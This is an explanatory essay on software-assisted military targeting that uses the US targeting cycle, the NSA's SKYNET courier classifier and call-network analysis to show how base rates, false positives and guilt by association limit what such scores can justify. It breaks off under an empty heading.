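# Machine-assisted targeting and the limits of quantitative analysis in lethal decisions

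## How does a machine help to choose a target, and who decides?

Machine-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, rank or describe people and places that an armed force or intelligence agency may then attack. The software sifts through more phone records, drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and databases of buildings than any staff could read in full. Its proposal of a person or place as a target is called a nomination. A program that proposes, ranks or summarises for a person who formally decides is called a decision-support system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military software, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems back to the 1970s. Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, while newer ones increasingly learn patterns from data.

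The dispute over these systems is largely about whether human approval is a meaningful check. A commander may approve a target after staff have worked on it for weeks, or after glancing at a score. An analyst can usually use a good photograph to confirm that the software has found a tank, but not that a man whose phone calls resemble a fighter's is actually a fighter. Much of what outsiders know about software that singles out people comes from leaks and from officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The procedure for using the software is better documented, at least for the United States.

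### From an order to an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on targeting, describes a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary". It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The manual divides targeting into six phases, which may overlap. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from 2026, uses the same six phases to explain a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

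In phase one, the commander sets objectives and guidance, including the criteria for identifying targets and the names of those who may validate them. Software does little in this phase beyond searching databases for targets that suit the objectives. But the criteria determine what both people and programs will look for later.

Most of the software discussed in public belongs to phase two, target development. Analysts study the enemy as a system, such as an air-defence network or an insurgency's leadership and finances. They pick out its parts and open an electronic folder for each candidate target. Much of the folder's content comes from a national intelligence database whose entries are copied across hundreds of sites. A board then validates the candidates by checking them against the commander's criteria, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Hospitals, schools and other protected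 places go on a separate no-strike list.

Before validation, intelligence agencies may help to check whether the candidate is what the analysts think it is, in a further, optional review that the manual calls vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have a civilian use as well as a military one, arguing that vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. An unfavourable result does not bind the commander. Just Security places the probable failure behind the Minab strike in this second phase.

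In phase three, staff match weapons to targets. Their programs calculate the probability of a given level of damage from the target's size, shape and hardness and the altitude and angle of the attack. Staff also estimate the harm to civilians nearby, though the manual forbids them to settle the question by numbers alone. These calculations all assume that the target has been correctly identified, so even a very exact estimate of what a bomb will do to a house doesn't show whether the house should have been on the target list.

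In phase four the commander approves, rejects or changes the prioritised list. Staff then assign aircraft, ships and other forces. In phase five the units plan and carry out the attacks. They must identify the target again and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Targets that turn up at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours, go through a compressed version of the whole process. The same general standards of diligence apply, but there may be less detail on file.

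In phase six, the military assesses what the attack did. The manual has an example from Afghanistan in September 2003. Analysts had used intercepts, informants and imagery to establish a target's pattern. One night they detected that pattern outside a remote village, and an AC-130 gunship attacked. The military assessed that the attack had killed eight of the enemy. A drone then spotted about 25 people leaving down a valley. The military took them for Taliban fighters, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. Results of this kind go back into the databases, so a wrong judgement about who died can become evidence in the next round of targeting.

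Formally, the commander decides, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the authority. By then, other people have settled much of the decision: the officers who drafted the criteria, the analyst who accepted an old database entry, and whoever chose the score at which a name appears on a screen.

### What the software does

Wood and colleagues object to the term "military AI" because it lumps together programs that have little in common and fail in different ways. Some programs detect objects such as vehicles, weapons or aircraft in a video feed. Others merge data from different sources, such as a platform sold by Palantir, an American data company, that combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says the platform can alert users whenever the data satisfy a rule they have set. Primer, another company, markets a program that picks Russian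 speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points.

Using software to score people is more sensitive. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. Intelligence officers told journalists that it rates individuals on factors such as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel says that a human operator must approve any attack. In the United States, the Maven Smart System combines some of these functions. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a March 2026 analysis, reports that Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage.

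The differences matter when judging reliability. A face-recognition program may do worse on some ethnic groups than on others, while a program that reads transcripts may flag a harmless local expression as a threat because nobody trained it on the dialect. Wood and colleagues add that a program for summarising intelligence and a program for nominating targets can make the same mistake, with the same degree of inaccuracy, but the mistake in nominating targets is closer to an attack.

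The military had similar worries before the current generation of systems. In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend automating steps of the cycle where possible, but warn against relying on automation for expertise. In their example, if one machine passes weather data straight to another, the person who receives the result may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster looked at the data, and may make a risky decision based on expired information.

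### Weapons that choose for themselves

With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular target. US policy on such weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had kept its 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, and that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

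A weapon's engineering does not always determine whether a person or the machine decides to attack. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone that can carry out an entire mission unaided, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Elsewhere, people have apparently let the machine attack without that approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. No person had selected the soldiers as targets; according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets within the area chosen for the attack.

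Sources disagree on whether US policy requires a human to pick every target. Defense One writes that it does, but *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The current standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Just Security notes has no agreed definition. The policy therefore does not appear to require a human to pick every target. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

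The directive applies to weapons. A program that compiles a target list can affect who dies without meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't fire anything.

### Lawful targets, named people and patterns

Under the law of war, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, a judgement that an object is a lawful target can go out of date. For example, a shop may be a lawful target while soldiers are positioned in it and become a civilian building again once they leave.

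Members of a state's armed forces are generally lawful targets because of their status, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been wounded too badly to fight. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Governments and lawyers disagree about how much of a role a person must have in a non-state armed group before losing a civilian's protection.

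Applying the test is harder still. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can generally perceive, from its functional ones, which are "often difficult to discern" and must be inferred. Sensors can detect a tank's shape, heat and radar reflection, but membership of an armed group is a relationship to an organisation that often issues no uniform and has good reason to hide who belongs to it. Movements and phone use may not distinguish a fighter from his brother, because the two may use the same road and shop, and sometimes the same phone.

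The sensors collect indications about such a man, which are single observations that someone takes to suggest membership, such as a call to a known commander or a new SIM card every month. There is a further difficulty with software that learns from examples, because its examples of members are people whom an intelligence service has already judged to be members, and some of those judgements may be wrong. By contrast, people can check a tank detector against photographs whose content nobody disputes.

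Some attacks on people start with a named person. In these attacks, which Americans often call personality strikes, staff believe that a particular man belongs to the group and then have to find him. They often follow a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or SIM card, rather than the man himself. The attack can go wrong because he should never have been on the list or because somebody else is carrying his phone.

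In a signature strike, the attackers act on a pattern of behaviour and may never learn the names of the people they kill. Armed men driving in convoy towards a front line might fit such a pattern, but so might smugglers or a village guard. Whether the strike hits fighters therefore depends on how well the pattern distinguishes them from other people who live in the same place and do many of the same things.

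Scoring software blurs the distinction between targeting a known individual and targeting someone who fits a pattern. It applies a pattern to a whole population and produces a list of names. An officer who reads the list sees an individual with an identity number, but the only evidence against that person may be that they fit the pattern.

### Counting the errors

In this hypothetical example, a system scores 1,000 people in a district, 100 of whom belong to an armed group. Someone has chosen a threshold, and the system flags anyone who scores above it.

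| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not members | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the searched population that belongs to the group, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent. The miss rate is the share of group members whom the system fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the group whom the system wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.

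Precision is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. The other 45 are outsiders. They make up 36 per cent of the list, but the false-positive rate is only 5 per cent because it measures them as a share of all outsiders. An officer who heard "5 per cent false positives" and concluded that one name in twenty on the list was wrong would underestimate the share of wrong names by a factor of about seven.

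Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If a stricter threshold flagged only 60 members and 9 outsiders, precision would rise to 87 per cent and the miss rate would double to 40 per cent. No statistic determines which setting is better, because that depends on how somebody weighs overlooking a fighter against killing a civilian. Whoever sets the threshold has done that weighing, knowingly or not, before the first name comes up for approval. In a real war, nobody knows all the figures in the table, because the true number of members is one of the things the system's users are trying to find out.

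Rates like these describe a system over many cases, but a commander reviewing a nomination has to judge that one case. For example, the software might flag a man because his phone called a militia leader's number eleven times.

The data may be wrong. The SIM card may have changed hands before the calls, or a clerk may have attached the number to the wrong name.

Does the inference follow? The record may be perfectly correct and the man may be the militia leader's cousin, or his mechanic.

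A reviewer who opens the same folder the software used and counts the same eleven calls can confirm that the software copied them correctly, but will not learn who was holding the phone or why he called.

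## If a classifier rarely errs, how many of the people it flags are the wrong ones?

In the hypothetical district above, one person in ten belonged to the armed group. The people intelligence agencies look for are often far rarer. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into groups) may then wrongly flag only one outsider in a thousand and still produce a list made up almost entirely of outsiders, because there are so many of them.

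The size of the effect follows from three numbers. Suppose the software searches N people, and write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate. The group has bN members, and the software flags a share 1 − m of them, which makes bN(1 − m) correct flags. The remaining (1 − b)N people are outsiders, and the software flags a share f of them, which makes (1 − b)Nf wrong flags. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

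precision = b(1 − m) ÷ (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

For the district, b is 0.1, m is 0.2 and f is 0.05, so precision is 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64 per cent, as before. Suppose the same software, with the same error rates, is used in a district where one person in a thousand is a member. The top of the fraction is then 0.0008 and the bottom is about 0.051, nearly all of it from wrong flags, so precision falls to 1.6 per cent.

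*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by the IBM engineer Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a medical example of this problem. Jonas and Harper imagined a test that detects a disease in 99 per cent of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of those who don't. One person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive result leads to a biopsy. If doctors tested all 300 million Americans, they would find 297,000 of the 300,000 sick people and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. About 9 per cent of the positive results would be correct.

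### SKYNET

The most detailed public figures for such a search in intelligence work come from SKYNET, an experiment at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the documents, and The Intercept (2015) published them. The main document, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), is a set of slides dated 5 June 2012. The analysts had the selectors of a handful of people they believed were couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find others who used their phones in a similar way.

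They worked from metadata, the records of which phone contacted which, when and through which part of the network, but not the content of the calls. They scanned about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They deliberately did not follow the known couriers' calls to other numbers, so a man could score highly without ever contacting a suspect. Someone who keeps changing SIM cards appears in the data as several selectors, so the 55 million selectors belonged to a smaller number of people.

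For each selector, the analysts computed 80 features, or numbers summarising behaviour. One was the number of different network cells a phone had used, and by that measure the couriers travelled more than the typical Pakistani phone user. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day. A second SKYNET presentation from 2012, also published by The Intercept, lists further cues: trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month, the people a traveller calls on arrival, overnight trips, visits to airports, "excessive SIM or handset swapping", and phones that only receive calls. Most of these fit many innocent people. A lorry driver makes overnight trips between cities and rings a customer on arrival, and someone short of money may keep a phone only to receive calls.

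The analysts' first detector averaged the known couriers' features into one typical courier, called the centroid, and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. It worked badly. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, the best version in their results table also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones.

A random forest did much better. It combines many decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a classification. A question might be whether a phone used more than a certain number of cells in a week, or made fewer than a certain number of calls. A single tree easily picks up accidental patterns in its training examples, so a random forest builds each tree from a random portion of the examples and features, then pools the results into a score. The accidental patterns tend to differ from tree to tree and partly cancel out.

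The analysts had only seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity known to belong to couriers with which to test the forest. They set aside each pair in turn, trained the forest to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the missing one scored. They compared these scores with those of 100,000 selectors drawn at random, assuming that none belonged to a courier. At the threshold that missed half of the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random selectors. The slide's title describes very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

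The analysts then looked for more examples. They searched the agency's own intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data cut the false-positive rate, at a 50 per cent miss rate, to 0.008 per cent. But the new examples were less reliable than the original seven. A number in a report about couriers may belong to someone else, such as a courier's brother. And by keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, the analysts had selected the examples partly by the behaviour the forest was supposed to discover.

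### From a rate to a number of phones

A false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent applied to 55 million selectors means 99,000 wrongly flagged phones, and a rate of 0.008 per cent means 4,400. Some press accounts pair the 99,000 total with the 0.008 per cent rate. Another figure in circulation, about 15,000, comes from applying 0.008 per cent to Pakistan's whole population.

Calculating precision also requires the number of real couriers, which the slides do not give and the NSA may not have known. The table uses two guesses for that number, assuming one phone per courier.

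| Real couriers | False-positive rate | Couriers flagged | Other phones flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

Even in the most favourable row, nine out of ten flagged phones belong to people who aren't couriers. At the lower error rate, half of the list would be right only if al-Qaeda's leaders had about 8,800 couriers. If they had 100, the classifier could flag no more than about one ordinary phone in 1.1 million for half of the list to be right.

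These figures are imprecise because the rate of 0.008 per cent comes from only eight phones in a random sample of 100,000. Another sample could easily have produced four or fourteen. Using the usual 95 per cent interval for so small a count, the total across Pakistan could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700, and that range accounts only for sampling error. The rate also assumes that none of the random phones belonged to couriers, which matters when the count is this small. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two of them, and one of the eight "false" alarms might well have been a courier correctly flagged.

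The miss rate is even less certain, because it is based on seven phones. If the threshold were the middle one of the seven scores, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from about 18 to 82 per cent, even if the seven were a fair sample of all couriers.

### The top of the list

An agency with limited staff would start with the highest scores instead of using that threshold, and the analysts tested this too. They ranked each courier they had set aside against the 100,000 random phones, took the reciprocal of its rank (1/2 for second place, 1/10 for tenth), and averaged the results. The first forest averaged 1/9.9, compared with roughly 1/23,000 for a random ordering.

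That is a huge improvement, but an average of reciprocals depends heavily on a few very high ranks. About 180 random phones outranked the middle courier in this test, so the three couriers above him must have supplied nearly all of the average. The extra training data cut the false-positive rate by a factor of more than twenty but made the ranking figure slightly worse, at 1/14. With so few cases, two measures can easily move in opposite directions.

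The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million selectors. They had no list of true couriers for this test, so they counted how many of the top scorers the agency was already "tasking" (had selected for surveillance). In the NSA's results, 100 phones chosen at random would contain 0.13 of these on average. The top 100 from the improved forest contained six, 46 times as many, and the top 500 contained 21. On one slide, the analysts concluded from the 21 that "we're on the right track".

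They probably were, if the aim was to find people of interest to the NSA. But a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. If the random baseline refers to the same 55 million selectors, it implies that the agency was already tasking around 70,000 of them, for all sorts of reasons. The Intercept noted that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and one person described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been phones the analysts had used to train the forest. The slides do not state whether the analysts removed those before counting. The test does not show who was using the other 479 phones in the top 500.

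### Ahmad Zaidan

The slides name one high scorer, "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", whose phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. "PROB" apparently means "probably". Ahmad Zaidan was then the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network. His slide has a photograph, a number from a US terrorist watch list and three descriptions: member of al-Qaeda, member of the Muslim Brotherhood, works for Al Jazeera.

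Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either organisation. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and al-Qaeda had used him to get its recordings on air. In 2002 a man handed him a cassette of bin Laden speaking, and in 2004 someone left another tape at the office gate. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, said that by this standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect". In a letter of August 2010, found after his death, bin Laden discussed a documentary that Zaidan was planning and told his deputies to keep out of the details of how it was run. This suggests that he treated Zaidan as a reporter. The NSA declined to explain the label, and the presentation contains no evidence for it.

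The forest measured how closely Zaidan resembled a courier, and it may have been right about that, so the case does not prove that it failed. Zaidan travelled between the same cities as couriers, met some of the same people and received messages from the same leader. An agency that wanted to locate bin Laden had an obvious use for the phone of a man who met him. The al-Qaeda label did not come from the forest. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so somebody had presumably opened a file on him earlier, and the analysts added the old label to the new score. Any judgement that he was an enemy depends on why he was meeting these people, which could not be determined from the records.

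Zaidan has since left journalism for politics. Jordan Daily reported that Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, appointed him a media adviser in August 2025 and that analysts saw this as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, "or at least with one of its former figures". He still held the post a year later, according to Ajel News' *Syrian presidential adviser hails SDF dissolution as 'day of joy'* (2026). The appointment is somewhat relevant to the slide's second label, which he denied, but not to the first.

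### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became SKYNET's best-known critic. According to SC Magazine, he considered random forests a good method but thought that the NSA had too little training data, that the data were unrepresentative, and that the validation was inadequate.

The slides support all three complaints. Six couriers at a time are very few examples for a method with 80 features to choose from. They are also unrepresentative, because they are the couriers the NSA had managed to identify. A more careful courier who left his phone at home is missing from both the training data and the test, so the 50 per cent miss rate applies at best to the kind of courier the agency already knew how to find. The slides also leave it unclear whether the analysts trained and tested the forest on different random phones. If they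 reused the same ones, the forest could have partly memorised them, and it would do worse on other phones in Pakistan.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, a summary of a press article, went further. It quotes Ball calling the methods "ridiculously optimistic" and suggests that many of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes since 2004 may have been innocent. That may be true, but the slides are not evidence for it. They date from eight years after the start of that count, label their results preliminary, and mention no strike. There was also a practical reason to follow a courier rather than kill him, since he could lead to the people he worked for. The CIA found bin Laden's house by tracking a courier.

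Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his place on the SKYNET list had put him on the "Kill List", a common name for the people it has approved for lethal attack. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his part of the case. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that he was on the SKYNET list, but found that he had not alleged that anyone on it had been the target of a strike. The ruling addressed whether he had alleged enough to sue. The court heard no evidence about how the agencies used the scores, and the government did not have to disclose any.

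People who believe that the scores led to killings often quote Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said "We kill people based on metadata" in a debate with the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University in April 2014. Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* recounts that Hayden was responding to Cole, who had just quoted a former NSA lawyer's view that with enough metadata "you don't really need content". Hayden also urged the audience to distinguish "what might be done with what is being done", according to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014).

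Hayden was in a position to know, so his remark is good evidence that metadata has contributed to killings, but it is weak evidence about SKYNET because he left the CIA in 2009, three years before the slides. He could also have meant personality strikes, in which staff follow the phone of a man they have already identified. The low precision in the table applies only to picking unknown people out of millions.

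### Is a flag only a lead?

Defenders of such systems usually say that a flag only tells analysts where to look. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that he would expect people to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says that the NSA's scores were unlikely to have selected targets on their own, and that metadata was more likely one of several sources.

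The defence is arithmetically sound. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, an analyst who picked a phone at random would have one chance in 550,000 of finding a courier. Picking from a list with a precision of 1.1 per cent raises the chance to one in 89. That is an enormous gain for anyone deciding where to spend a month of work, even though 88 of the 89 leads go nowhere, but the same list would be a monstrous basis for killing people.

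Whether the defence succeeds therefore depends on what happens between the lead and the attack. Suppose investigators examine all 4,450 flagged phones, keep 90 per cent of the couriers and clear 95 per cent of the others. They are left with 45 couriers and 220 other people, a precision of 17 per cent. A second check of the same quality would raise precision to 79 per cent, leaving about 40 couriers and 11 others, so about one in five of the people still flagged would be the wrong person.

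That calculation also overstates how well the checks work, because it assumes that they make unrelated mistakes. A second analyst who studies the same phone's travel will tend to find the same travel suspicious. Even a new source may repeat the error. An informant could have truthfully reported that Zaidan met al-Qaeda's leaders, so clearing him required someone to ask what the meetings were for.

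Just Security also points out that agencies build elaborate tools for identifying targets but put far fewer resources into establishing that someone is a civilian. A man whose phone records look suspicious may stay on the list because nobody has looked for evidence that he is a civilian. The article acknowledges that informants and soldiers on the ground also make mistakes, and finds no special legal reason to distrust a classifier more than them. The important question is how much weight decision-makers give the classifier's results, which the US government has not disclosed.

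### The argument before SKYNET

The dispute was already familiar by 2012. Jonas and Harper had opposed what they called predictive data mining, the search of large databases for patterns that mark out unknown terrorists. Their first objection was that there was too little data to learn from. Companies have millions of examples of shopping and many thousands of examples of credit card fraud each year, but terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. Their second objection was that the searches would produce too many false positives. Marketers accept being wrong about more than 90 per cent of the people they write to, because a wasted letter costs about a dollar. Wrongly investigating someone for terrorism does much more harm, and it takes investigators away from better leads.

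Jonas and Harper's best example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He searched records on people in America for traits that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were among the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent, but in the terms used here it is a precision of 0.4 per cent. The false-positive rate was 1,195 people out of nearly 300 million, or about 0.0004 per cent, a twentieth of SKYNET's best figure. Asher also made his list when it was already widely known who the hijackers were and how they had operated.

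A month later K. A. Taipale, who ran a centre for technology policy, told the Senate that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that critics who cited false positives misunderstood how agencies would use the tools (Taipale, 2007). This argument works against Jonas and Harper's strongest claim, that such searches are essentially useless, because a list can be mostly wrong and still save investigators time. It doesn't address their point about what is lost when investigators follow false leads.

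The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* between the two, in 2008. It rejected automated terrorist identification as neither feasible nor desirable. It saw a use for software that looks for patterns analysts already have reason to think suspicious, partly because this forces terrorists to abandon methods that have worked for them. But it wanted such results to guide only the use of scarce investigators, and said nobody should take an action such as an arrest or a search "solely on the basis of a data mining result". The council did not discuss killing, but a result too weak to justify a search also seems too weak to justify a missile strike.

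The council also questioned whether further inquiry is harmless. Investigators who follow up a flag have to search the private records of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and those people may be inconvenienced and lose some of their freedoms.

### What better models change

Machine learning has improved greatly since 2012, and some of the old objections have weakened. A current system could draw on speech, text and images as well as call records, and might distinguish a courier from a lorry driver where SKYNET could not. A lower false-positive rate means fewer people wrongly flagged. Software can also do part of the follow-up work, such as translating messages or comparing a man's travel with his employer's delivery schedule, which lets investigators check thousands of leads they would once have ignored.

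No model changes how many couriers there are. If there are 100 among 55 million phones, a system that finds half of them must still get down to one false alarm in 1.1 million before its list is even half right. (Base rates vary a lot, and Lavender, the Israeli system, searched a population in which members of armed groups were much more common.)

It would be hard to confirm that a model had become that good. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was so low, a tester would need to run the model on more than three million ordinary phones without a single false alarm. If the model flagged a phone, someone would have to find out whether its owner was a courier. The council calls this kind of knowledge ground truth and observed that it is "rarely available" in tracking terrorists. A bank learns that it has wrongly blocked a card when the customer complains, but an agency may never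 learn that it was wrong about a man in Waziristan, especially if he has been killed.

Better models also cannot recover information missing from the data. If a reporter and a courier have identical records of calls and journeys, any model that uses only those records must give them the same score.

People can change the population they search. Jonas and Harper made an exception for data that investigators had already narrowed to a group containing many real terrorists. If other intelligence reduced the 55 million phones to 5,000, of which 50 belonged to couriers, then at SKYNET's best error rates the classifier would flag 25 couriers and, on average, less than one other person.

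That result is too optimistic, because a false-positive rate measured on one population does not carry over to another. The 4,950 other people in the smaller group would live in the same valleys or use the same roads as the couriers, so they would be harder to tell apart from them. The NSA's analysts found that their centroid detector did "much worse" when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. If the false-positive rate in the smaller group rose to 1 per cent, the forest would flag about 50 wrong people along with 25 couriers. Its precision would then be 34 per cent, which is still thirty times the precision of searching the whole country.

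Jonas and Harper preferred to narrow the search by starting from known suspects and following their connections. Before September 2001, the CIA knew of two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. The two men lived together in San Diego, where al-Hazmi was listed in the phone book, and other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card with one another. Jonas and Harper argued that investigators could have uncovered much of the plot by following those links, without any predictive model.

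## What can a network of phones and contacts show about one person?

The method Jonas and Harper preferred, following the connections of people already under suspicion, is a form of link analysis. Analysts draw a graph in which each point, or node, stands for a person, phone, house or bank account, and each line, or edge, stands for a recorded connection, such as a call or a shared address. Starting from a suspect eases the base-rate problem, but an edge records only that two things were connected, and somebody still has to work out why.

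### Expanding from a suspect

Analysts start with a phone they already associate with a suspect. They collect its call records and add every number it has been in contact with, which gives them the phones one hop away. Repeating this for each of those numbers gives them the phones two hops away.

If every phone has 100 contacts, the first hop from a suspect's phone reaches 100 phones. Each of those has 99 other contacts, so a second hop can add 9,900 more, for a total of 10,000. A third hop could bring the total to almost a million. The real totals are usually lower because people's contacts overlap, but one call to a mobile company's helpline can connect the suspect to much of the country unless someone removes the helpline from the data.

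The share of people who belong to the suspect's group falls as the network widens. If the group has 50 other members and 20 of them are among his 100 direct contacts, one in five people at the first hop belongs to it. If the remaining 30 are all at the second hop, they make up 0.3 per cent of the 9,900 people there.

### Who looks important

Nobody can investigate 10,000 people closely, so analysts rank them, often by a measure of centrality. The simplest is degree, the number of edges a node has. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other nodes, a node gets one point if it is on the only shortest route, or half a point if it is on one of two equally short routes. People with high betweenness look like go-betweens whose removal would split the network.

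In a hypothetical village, a commander calls two fighters, his deputy, and a mediator. The mediator negotiates with two district officials over prisoners. Both fighters and three villagers who have no part in the war call a shopkeeper who sells phone credit. The deputy is careful and calls only the commander.

| Person | In contact with | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shopkeeper | two fighters, three villagers | 5 | 24.5 |
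| Commander | two fighters, deputy, mediator | 4 | 27.5 |
| Mediator | commander, two officials | 3 | 17 |
| Each fighter | commander, shopkeeper | 2 | 10 |
| Deputy | commander | 1 | 0 |
| Each villager | shopkeeper | 1 | 0 |
| Each official | mediator | 1 | 0 |

The mediator scores 17 because the two officials can reach each other (one pair) and the eight other people (16 pairs) only through him. He scores higher than both fighters on both measures. The shopkeeper has more contacts than the commander. The deputy, who would take over if the commander died, has the same scores as a villager who buys phone credit.

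The arithmetic is correct and the records are complete. The shopkeeper is central to the village's calls, and the shop would be a good place to start for an analyst who wanted to know how news travels there. But centrality measures a person's position in the call traffic, and someone can hold that position without belonging to the armed group.

### The phone and the person holding it

In a graph made from call records, the nodes are usually selectors, and analysts have to infer who uses each one. A SIM card has one identifier and the handset has another. When a man puts a new SIM card into his old phone, the handset's identifier can connect the two cards. If he has sold the phone to his cousin, the same reasoning wrongly links the cousin to the man's earlier calls. A family that shares one phone may appear as a single person.

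*Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026), a Los Angeles Times report from Lebanon, describes a case in which a call before the strike established that the right man was holding the phone, whatever the purpose of the call. Ahmad Turmus, 62, was a liaison between Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and party, and the residents of his village, Talloosah. On 16 February 2026 he switched off his smartphone and left it at home while he went to a meeting in a nearby village. Soon after he returned and turned it on, an Israeli officer called, addressed him by name and asked whether he wanted to die with the people around him or alone. Turmus said "Alone", walked out to his car and drove off, and two missiles hit it within half a minute.

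*Imagining people, targeting phones* (Markussen and Martins, 2026) uses the term "decoupling" for separating oneself from a phone, as Turmus did that day. It describes decoupling as one way people resist targeting that treats a person and their device as one thing. Decoupling also makes the data less reliable. If a fighter leaves his phone with his brother, the brother's location will be recorded as the fighter's.

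### Why two people spoke

An analyst could have known who was using Turmus's phone and still have been unsure what his role was. His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to administrative work. Israel said he was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. One of his sons, a Hezbollah fighter, was killed in early 2024, and the booby-trapped pagers that Israel detonated that September injured another. A map of his contacts would have placed him among fighters whichever account was true. The reason he was moved from surveillance to the kill list is not public.

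Vasji Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia who has studied metadata-based targeting, told Bulos that software misclassifies relatives, propagandists and money handlers as combatants because they have similar communication patterns.

Treating contact with a member as a sign of membership is guilt by association. It has some basis, because members do call one another, and such contact can be a good reason to look more closely at somebody. But it is weaker evidence where many other people have the same contacts. Few people in a large city may ever call a Hezbollah official, but in Talloosah, a village that supported the movement, the man whose job was to restore water and electricity would have heard from nearly everyone.

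Some links are also more informative than others. A phone call may be a wrong number, whereas the September 2001 hijackers shared addresses and a credit card, which people rarely do with a casual acquaintance.

### When calls are missing

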